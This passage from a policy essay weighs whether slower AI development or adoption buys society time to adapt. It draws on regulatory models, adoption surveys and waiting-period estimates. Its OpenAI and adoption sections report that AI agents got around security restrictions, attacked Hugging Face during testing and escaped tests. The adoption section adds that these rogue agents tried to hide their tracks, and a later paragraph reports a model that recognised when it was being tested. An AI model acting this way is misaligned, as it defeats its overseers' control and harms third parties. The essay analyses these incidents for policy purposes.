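Without regulation, the developer in this model tests on too many people, because it bears only part of the harm and is more optimistic than the public. A tax on actual damage does not fully correct this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. The regulator cannot adjust the tax for optimism either, because a developer could pretend to be worried to get a lower rate. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows release or orders a limited test, then uses the test results to decide whether to allow wider release. Britain introduced a similar scheme in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed. However, the proposal works only if the product can be withdrawn, and a test may show only short-run effects.

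### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes. At each date, the company decides how far to scale up, by developing the technology further or deploying it more widely, and it can never scale down. The technology is either good, so that more of it benefits society, or bad, so that more of it does harm. The two kinds of learning can interact. For instance, a side effect might appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed.

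A regulator wants to steer a company without knowing exactly what the company knows or wants. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and may suffer less from harm or gain more from success than society does. The regulator could tax the company, cap it or do both. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator work out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself using only its own information, then make that path a ceiling. The company faces no penalty below the ceiling, which rises faster after good news and stops rising after bad news.

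Their first theorem is that no tax, cap or combination of the two has a better worst case than the ceiling, however the company learns and whatever its preferences within the range the model allows. None of these policies can guarantee a better result than direct control, because the company might know no more than the regulator. The ceiling never does worse than direct control. The company wants to expand at least as much as society does, so if it chooses to stay below the ceiling, society benefits too.

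The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to its policy. Other rules might have an equally good worst case when the regulator announces them, but it would later have reason to replace them. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the moving ceiling is the only one among the rules with the best worst case that the regulator would never have reason to replace. A company therefore can't gain by expanding early in the hope that the regulator will give in.

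In the two-year example, if people can learn only by using the technology, and a trial at one-tenth of full scale shows whether it is safe, the ceiling is one-tenth in the first year. In the second year, it rises to full scale if the technology is safe and stays at one-tenth if it is dangerous. A company that ignored harm would immediately use the technology as much as the ceiling allowed, and the expected value to society would be 0.64, as calculated earlier. If the company already knew whether its technology was safe, and cared enough about harm to act on that knowledge, it would never start using a dangerous one, and the expected value would rise to 0.88.

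These results depend on the demanding assumptions that the regulator knows the odds and society's gains and losses, and can enforce an absolute limit. The model has only one company, so it leaves out rivals in other countries that face no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set limits, who should set them and how to enforce them are still open questions. They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That version of their paper is dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

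Slower scaling also gives people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a bad technology can become good over time, at a rate that doesn't increase with scale, because large-scale harm may be harder to fix. Both theorems still hold, with a ceiling that accounts for these possible repairs. Suppose people in the two-year example have an even chance of fixing a dangerous technology during the first year, whether they run the trial or wait. The one-tenth trial is then worth 0.80 instead of 0.64. Waiting is worth 0.30 instead of nothing, even if nobody learns whether the technology was dangerous, because the chance of danger has halved.

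### What real safeguards need

Most kinds of adaptation need some use followed by some time, in very different proportions.

| What people have to learn or build | What it mostly needs | What happens if use stays small |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term effects on children | Time | Little changes, if enough children take part |
| Election safeguards | Elections, which come on fixed dates | Each vote is a weaker test |
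| Court precedent | A first case, then time for appeals | The first case may come later |
| A list of the ways systems fail | Use in many different settings | Rare failures stay hidden for longer |
| Skill at spotting AI's mistakes | Practice | People without access do not learn |
| Effects of nearly everyone using AI | Very wide use | Nobody sees them |

Adaptation can depend on elapsed time, on use, or on both. A country that tries new defences against deepfakes at one national election may wait years to test them at the next, though smaller elections can help. People can learn in an afternoon that a chatbot invents references, but only if they have access to one. Learning that asbestos causes cancer took both use and time, because doctors needed exposed workers to study and most of the cancers took decades to appear.

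A well-designed trial can provide as much evidence about a harm as a great deal of ordinary use. The Turkish experiment on chatbots and mathematics detected the harm to learning with fewer than a thousand students. Millions of students had already used chatbots, but nobody had discovered the harm because there was no comparison group. Wide use generates evidence only if someone collects it, and for many harms a year of careful trials may provide more evidence than a year of unrecorded use.

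Even good trials of individuals miss some harms. If one bank uses an AI model to decide when to sell shares, its mistakes mostly hurt that bank. If most banks use the same model, they may all sell at once and cause a crash. One job applicant who writes a better letter with AI gains an advantage, but once every applicant does so, employers can no longer learn much from letters. A small trial would falsely reassure people about both. Researchers can get closer by testing whole groups, as the planned Bradford trial of social media would do with school year groups, but nobody can run a trial of a whole financial system. Wide use may be the only way to observe such harms, and by then many people depend on the technology, the dilemma Collingridge described.

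### Time or experience in older technologies

Researchers have long debated a similar question about whether costs fall with time or with production. Under Wright's law, the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Under a general form of Moore's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested these and other rules on 62 technologies, fitting each rule to earlier data and checking its predictions against later data. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind.

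The effects of time and production experience on costs were hard to separate because production usually grew at a steady percentage rate. Suppose costs fall by 20% whenever cumulative production doubles, and cumulative production grows by 30% a year. Costs then fall by about 8% every year, as they could if they depended on time alone. Only a change in production growth would distinguish the two. With cumulative production growing by 15% a year instead, costs would fall by about 4% a year if experience were the cause, but still by about 8% if time were.

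Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War, when government orders rather than falling prices drove output up. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time.

Costs are an imperfect guide to harms, because factory owners pay for their own inefficiency, while harms often fall on people who didn't cause them. Road deaths are a closer comparison. In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed, using 1938 figures for 20 countries, found that countries with more vehicles per person had fewer deaths per vehicle. Under his formula, a country that doubled its vehicles while its population stayed the same would have 37% fewer deaths per vehicle but 26% more deaths in total. Since all the figures came from the same year, time can't explain the pattern, though wealth might. Time, or the safety measures that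 came with it, also mattered, because the formula gives roughly 12,000 deaths for Britain in 1985, more than twice the actual number.

The same problem affects attempts to measure how well people are adapting to AI. Use has grown quickly since 2022, so improvements in how people handle AI could come from more experience or more time. Comparing countries or schools that adopted AI at different dates would help separate the two.

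### OpenAI's case for learning by release

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for learning about AI by using it. The company wanted to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each. It expected a gradual transition to let people adapt and put regulation in place while the stakes were fairly low. It argued that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also said that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, and that AI developers might need to slow down together at critical moments.

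OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, makes explicit the main assumption that AI progress is continuous. If it is, the company can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. If AI instead jumped suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, the company could only practise for that moment and treat existing systems with great caution. OpenAI gives this reasoning to explain why it withheld GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For systems whose risks become unacceptable, it suggests limiting access to trusted users or releasing only the AI's outputs.

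Guerreiro and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2025 that the only way to deal with AI's risks was to "ship product and learn". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from real use also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from outside the company. Ijaz's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company* reports a former OpenAI policy researcher's criticism that the company was changing its account of its approach to safety. GPT-2 is a poor example of refusing to learn by release, because OpenAI published larger and larger versions of it over about nine months.

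OpenAI's best evidence comes from limited internal use of a model that could work for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model got around security restrictions in ways the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode supports learning by use over waiting, since the existing tests had missed the problem. It is weaker support for public release, because the company learned this from use by a small number of people.

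OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day before it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack came from a test, not from customers' use, so it shows a weakness in all the models above, in which harm grows with the scale of use. If a trial of a dangerous technology at one-tenth scale did as much harm as full use, the trial in the two-year example would be worth −1.52 instead of 0.64, which is worse than full use from the start. Small trials are useful for finding faults that hurt a few users at a time, but they are a poor way to find out whether a system would do something irreversible.

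OpenAI now gives more weight to proof before the next step. It resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the previous update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 30 November 2026, it proposed shared standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. Koh and Sanguanmoo's ceiling also moves with the evidence, but no regulator yet has the power to enforce such limits. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and to make the first one depend largely on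 whether people can still monitor the models.

Another objection is that the people who learn from a release are often not the people who need to act. The public learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents only after the company told California's attorney general. Society has adapted slowly to deepfakes, though OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* expresses confidence that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". Regulators and researchers who see incident reports can learn much sooner from the same amount of use.

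The idea that society learns about AI by using it is a stronger argument against restricting release than against slowing capabilities, because people can keep using existing systems while the next ones take longer to arrive. Suppose a company replaces its main model every six months and each model has 100 million users. People get 600 million user-months of experience with each model before the next one arrives. If progress ran at half the pace, they would get 1.2 billion user-months and twice as much time to study the results.

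Some lessons come only from more capable systems. OpenAI said in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and in 2026 it found that its new model tried to get around restrictions that had usually made earlier models give up. Slower progress would have postponed both this behaviour and its discovery. Learning later is a bigger problem for a company that slows down alone, because it may have to defend itself against rivals' systems before it has studied anything like them.

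## Does slow adoption already give society enough time?

If firms and public bodies take decades to adopt each new AI system, society may have time to learn from it even if AI development doesn't slow. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. But they think the change will be slow enough for people to steer, even if AI's capabilities advance suddenly.

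### Why a leap in capability might not mean a leap in effects

In this argument, AI moves from the laboratory into society in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms start to use the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. A delay at any stage holds back the later ones.

Turning a method into a dependable product can take a long time. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which is only part of a lawyer's job. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades. Mistakes on real roads can kill people, so developers could expand each round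 of practice only a little.

Institutions are also slow to trust new methods with important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. As an example of what can go wrong with more complex methods, the essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

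Where safety matters less, organisations still have to reorganise to benefit from a new technology. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

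Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy however fast the methods improve, because most benefits and harms come from deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that people therefore "don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". They want governments to build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments, and they oppose confining powerful models to a few companies. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that such restrictions make shocks more sudden when they come.

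The history of electricity is better evidence that benefits arrive slowly than that harms do. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that bottlenecks hold back both good and bad effects because "there are so many things that have to go right". That is a good reason to expect a bank to take years to profit from AI, but a thief who uses AI to rob the bank needs far fewer things to go right.

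### How fast adoption has been

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since 2024. Their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) found that, overall, people had taken it up faster than the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. By August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. At a similar point, roughly 20% used personal computers and 30% used the internet.

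As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the comparison favors AI because computers were expensive and chatbots can be free. It also counts someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who uses AI all day. Other measures give different results.

| What the survey counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 44.6%, August 2024 | 60.8%, August 2026 |
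| US workers who use it in their jobs | 33.3%, August 2024 | 40.5%, August 2026 |
| Share of all US work hours spent using it | 0.5–3.5%, August 2024 | 5.3%, August 2026 |
| US firms that use AI | about 18%, November 2025 | about 22%, July 2026 |
| Firms with revenue over $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27%, 2025 | 40%, 2026 |
| Firms that report any effect on operating profit | about 37%, 2025 | 37%, 2026 |

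The latest figures in the top three rows come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports the economists' surveys. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* gives the 2024 figures for adults and workers. The firm figures come from the US Census Bureau and the consultancy McKinsey.

The share of work hours spent using AI grew between 1.5-fold and 11-fold in two years. The range is wide because the 2024 estimate was uncertain. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it grew 64-fold over the same period. The two measures have different units, and the share of hours can't exceed 100%, but the gap is what we would expect if capability and adoption move at different speeds.

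Workplace use may even have stalled. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers using it rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026, but was back to its November level by August. The fall could be a summer effect or survey noise. Keen users seem to be using AI more. In polling by the research organisation Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*). But Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had already found 24% using chatbots daily in February, so the measured level depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

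### Why the measures disagree

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, roughly one in seven people in the world. An individual can start using a chatbot in a minute without anyone's permission. A firm has to choose a supplier, check the legal risks and decide what data to share, so AI use is less common among firms than among workers. Some employees use AI before their employer has made any decision about it.

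The share of firms using AI also counts a small business as much as a large one. For example, an economy might have 95 firms with ten workers each and five with a thousand. If only the five large firms used AI, 5% of firms would be using it, but those firms would employ 84% of the workers.

Changing how a firm works takes longest, and a firm whose staff only use AI to write emails faster has not yet made that change. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". An earlier version of the study found that in 80% of occupations, and for 40% of job tasks, at least one in five workers used generative AI, though usually fewer than half did. If workers who use AI put in average hours, the tracker's figures imply that they spend about 13% of their working time with it, or five hours of a 40-hour week. Averaged across all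 workers, including those who don't use it, AI saves about 50 minutes in such a week.

Narayanan's slides match each stage with different evidence: benchmarks for methods, trials with professionals for products, surveys for early adoption and economic statistics for the final adaptation. ChatGPT's user count and McKinsey's profit figures therefore measure different stages. The figures support the essay's prediction of slow reorganisation but do not show that every use of AI spreads slowly.

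Adoption could also speed up. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, agrees in a 2026 column in Mint that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly. But he argues that AI companies' enormous spending on training puts them under pressure to find revenue. Anthropic, for example, has launched a joint venture that places its engineers inside other companies to push the use of AI. Once one bank has a much better chatbot, its rivals will feel they need one too. Rajan thinks society isn't ready for faster adoption and supports slowing the construction of data centres so that regulation can catch up.

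### Harms that spread at the speed of individual use

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reported no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. Medical advice may now be an example. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 American adults, 20% used chatbots for it. A hospital has to buy a diagnostic tool, test it and answer to regulators, while a patient at home can just ask a chatbot. In the same survey, 10% used chatbots for emotional support, and 4%, which would be about ten million people, used them for companionship.

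Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. In their essay, they contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where blame is much harder to assign. They expect some uses of AI to resemble each. They also call slow regulation a problem even if diffusion doesn't accelerate. In the 2025 guide, they add that AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted did not materialise.

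The delay from slow adoption can be added to the earlier calculation of response lags. Let *D* be the extra years that an irreversible harm needs to spread, beyond what the first noticeable harm needed. A safeguard then arrives in time if

*wS* + *D* > *f* + *gS*.

In the earlier example, the window was four years and the lag was six. Slower AI progress lengthened both the window and four years of the lag, while the other two years stayed fixed, so no slowdown was enough. If the worse harm also takes three more years to spread, the safeguard arrives in time even at the present pace of progress. Delayed adoption can therefore work where slower progress fails, because it gives legislators more time with the same systems without delaying the evidence they are waiting for.

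But *D* can be zero or negative. Suppose that the small, noticeable harms appear only after many people use a kind of AI, while the irreversible harm could come from a single system in a laboratory. Slow adoption would then delay the early harms that serve as a warning, but not the irreversible one. In the example with four calendar years and two stretching ones, progress had to slow to less than half its present speed. If *D* is −2, progress has to slow to less than a third of its present speed.

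### Harms that need no adoption at all

If a company runs an AI system on powerful computers and can't contain it, the system can do damage without anyone else adopting it. The break-ins of 2026 began in testing, before the models involved had any customers. The victims only had to be connected to the internet, which was widely adopted decades ago.

Misuse doesn't require much adoption either. A criminal group can start using a new hacking tool the day it gets access, but the hospitals and power companies it attacks may take years to install better defences. The essay argues that AI often helps defenders more than attackers because defenders can search their own systems for faults first. But this only helps if they fix the faults they find, and the essay's own account of slow institutions gives reason to doubt that they will.

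AI could also speed up AI research while hardly anyone outside the leading companies uses the newest models. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, producing models capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. The leading companies also adopt AI unusually quickly because they use their own products and can check much of the resulting code by running it. In this respect AI research is more like AlphaZero's games than like driving, although large experiments still need scarce computing power.

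Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their argument holds even if AI improves itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. A more capable model still can't make a drug trial finish early or give itself authority over a bank. In August 2026 they also published early evidence in *At a glance*, from two case studies, that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are limited evidence, and this could change, since OpenAI reports that its models' success on longer research tasks doubled between March and October. The outside limits are also weaker against hacking, since attackers act without authorization.

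In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that their earlier essay paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now think agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and call for urgent action.

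They still regard the break-ins as mainly a failure of security. Known methods of AI control, which monitor and restrict agents regardless of their goals, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want more investment in these methods, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think standards for how AI companies govern themselves should be a key way to manage the pace of frontier AI development. If companies had to meet those standards before they could continue training, the standards could slow a careless company without setting one pace for every company.

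Kapoor and Narayanan also say the incidents support their view that AI progress is continuous, because rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is some evidence that warnings can come early. But the known cases would look like this even if some agents hid their tracks well, because those agents would not have been caught.

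### Which harms slow adoption delays

| Harm | What has to happen first | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large job losses | Firms redesign their work around AI | Yes, perhaps by decades |
| Faulty decisions in hospitals or courts | Institutions buy and trust the systems | Yes, while they control access |
| A crash caused by banks using the same model | Most banks adopt it | Yes, but the danger stays hidden until they do |
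| Bad medical advice, or dependence on a companion | Individuals open an app | Very little |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | A few skilled attackers get access | Very little, and slow defenders make it worse |
| Agents escaping from tests | A company runs the agents | No |
| AI speeding up AI research | A few companies use their own models | No |

Slow adoption is a good reason not to slow AI development for the sake of jobs alone, provided that governments use the time it gives them and competition doesn't shorten it. It isn't reassuring about the bottom three rows. If an agent might escape during testing, the safeguard has to work before the company runs the agent, which may be months before any customer sees it. Far fewer organisations have to change than when a whole economy adapts, because only a few companies build such agents, but the time they have depends on how quickly the next model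 arrives.

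## How much time could slower development buy?

The companies that build frontier models could choose to delay the next one. Amodei called for this in September 2026. In late November he said how many days he had in mind, which let others estimate how much time his plan would buy.

### What Amodei wants the time for

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compares slowing down to fix their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't. He believes that if researchers used a slowdown to spend "even an extra year or two" on alignment before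 models reached critical abilities, the risk would fall greatly.

This reasoning applies better to alignment research than to the rest of society. By 2023, legislators facing deepfakes, teachers facing chatbots and the drafters of the EU AI Act already had problems to work on, and they could have benefited from a year without new ones.

Amodei wants to slow AI progress while letting companies continue to train models. His September essay proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation based on these proposals. The legislation would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safeguards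 lagged behind their capabilities. It would also limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially.

As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a shorter version with a 14-day wait. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

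Outsiders can't easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the 14-day rule exempts safety and security work, so the company decides which research counts as improving capabilities. Anthropic also described the pretraining delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and this is some evidence that the delay is real.

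### How many days a waiting period buys

Lifland (2026) estimated how much a waiting period would delay AI progress in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published the day after Amodei's November essay. He used the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research and assumed that the waiting period would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Under these assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. These are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter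 or longer.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, asked how long the same waits would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. They say the delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

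A rough formula, which is not the one the forecasters used, gives similar results. Suppose the speed of AI research depends on how good the models in use are. With a waiting period of *L* days, researchers always work with the models of *L* days earlier, and a milestone arrives late by about

*L* × ln(*k*),

where *k* is how many times faster research has become by then. If research becomes 2.7 times faster, the delay is about as long as the wait. If it becomes 7.4 times faster, the delay is twice as long. These two values reproduce Lifland's medians for a 14-day wait, though the formula overstates the effect of longer waits. If AI does not speed up research at all, *k* is 1 and the wait buys nothing. A waiting period therefore slows only the part of progress that comes from AI improving AI, and does nothing about growth that comes from more money and more chips.

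Postponing one pretraining run gains even less time. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly low.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. In their results, a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, down from 2.6 for a 14-day wait. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since each added day produces less delay.

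Limiting computing power could give society more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their computers and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities research from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something longer-lasting.

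Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that a long slowdown needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Amodei won't adopt even the 60-to-90-day wait without assurances that rivals will do the same. Häggström assumes six more generations of models before people lose control of AI, so Anthropic's rule, at 14 days per generation, would delay that by at most 84 days. His arithmetic gives a longer delay than Lifland's model because he assumes research stops completely during each wait.

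Extra days also matter less if tests cannot show whether a new model is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that, about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could tell when testers were testing it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

### What fits inside the time

The table sets these estimates beside responses from earlier cases that took roughly as long.

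| Measure | Estimated delay | Responses that took about as long |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | OpenAI stops a training run after an agent escapes, September 2026 (five days at most) |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–5 weeks | OpenAI announces its first training pause (28 days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack) |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 2–5 months | White House accord (70 days); US drug law after thalidomide (3 months) |
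| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body (9 months); EU ban on nudify tools (11 months) |
| Amodei's hoped-for extra time | 1–2 years | California's first companion chatbot law (20 months); COPPA (2 years) |
| Lifland's view of what alignment needs | Many years | GDPR and Britain's Online Safety Act (over 6 years each, from proposal to main duties) |

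So the waiting periods Amodei proposes could give companies time to fix software, change policies or make voluntary promises. A year would be enough to set up an industry body or add to an existing law. New laws that closely regulate how companies work have usually taken much longer. The table also makes the short delays look better than it should, because it omits the preparation that came before some responses and doesn't show whether those responses worked.

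A delay only has to cover the time by which a safeguard would otherwise be late, though, not the whole response lag. In the earlier invented example, the safeguard came two years late, so Amodei's "year or two" could close the gap only if it were the full two years. If a safeguard were going to be three months late, a 60-to-90-day waiting period might be enough. Small delays therefore help people most if they have already started preparing, and do almost nothing for people who will start only after a disaster.

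How late the safeguards would be depends on when dangerous systems arrive. Forecasts shortened in November after METR's report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on thezvi by a blogger who follows AI closely, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2018 gave reasons to expect gradual progress, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. 80,000 Hours' *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* argues that rules on self-improvement must be in place within three to nine months. If a waiting period added two months, that would become five to eleven months, still too short for most of the laws in the table. But if automated research is twenty years away, as some sceptics expect, there would be time for almost every response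 in the table without any slowdown.

### A head start for defenders

Developers can also give society time without slowing research, by letting defenders use a new system before attackers can. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

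The US government has imposed shorter delays. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under export controls, and an order that lets officials examine models for up to 30 days before release. All three slowed access to models, but companies could keep training new ones.

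Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period before a frontier ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can't permanently stop such abilities from spreading and should use the buffer to prepare. Its length depends largely on how far open models trail the frontier, because anyone can download their weights, and a criminal can use them without a company's permission. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months.

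Four months is enough to find and fix many software faults. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic's pretraining delay, which was shorter, allowed the company to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to judge that number without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic also had some of the best AI models and engineers in the world, while a small hospital may depend on a supplier that takes months to issue a fix.

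Four months is far too short to change encryption methods. In December 2026 three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking and cybersecurity. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, the government and eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. American officials had approved the first standards in 2024, but a 2022 presidential memorandum had set 2035 as the target for finishing most of the change, because organisations must replace encryption throughout their software and equipment.

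Staged release may lengthen the buffer if developers of open models depend on learning from released models, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Suppose Anthropic restricts a model for four months and open models normally trail by four months. If their developers can't start copying the model until its public release, defenders get about eight months, but they get only four if those developers work independently.

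Slower research at the frontier could shorten the buffer. Suppose open models are four months behind. If the leaders run at half speed for four months while open developers keep their usual pace, the gap shrinks to two months. But if open developers also slow to half speed, because they have less to copy, they would need eight months to match the leaders' current models instead of four.

The evidence suggests Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, would slow down at least partly if American developers did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. It estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers didn't follow American work, though it relies on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps. If so, delaying the release of American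 models would probably maintain or even widen the lead, while limiting American computing would shrink it. thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes the opposite view, that staggered releases would let Chinese models start closing the gap immediately while the public fell further behind what the companies have internally. The public would then learn about new abilities later, which is a drawback even if Chinese models don't catch up.

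### The case against pacing

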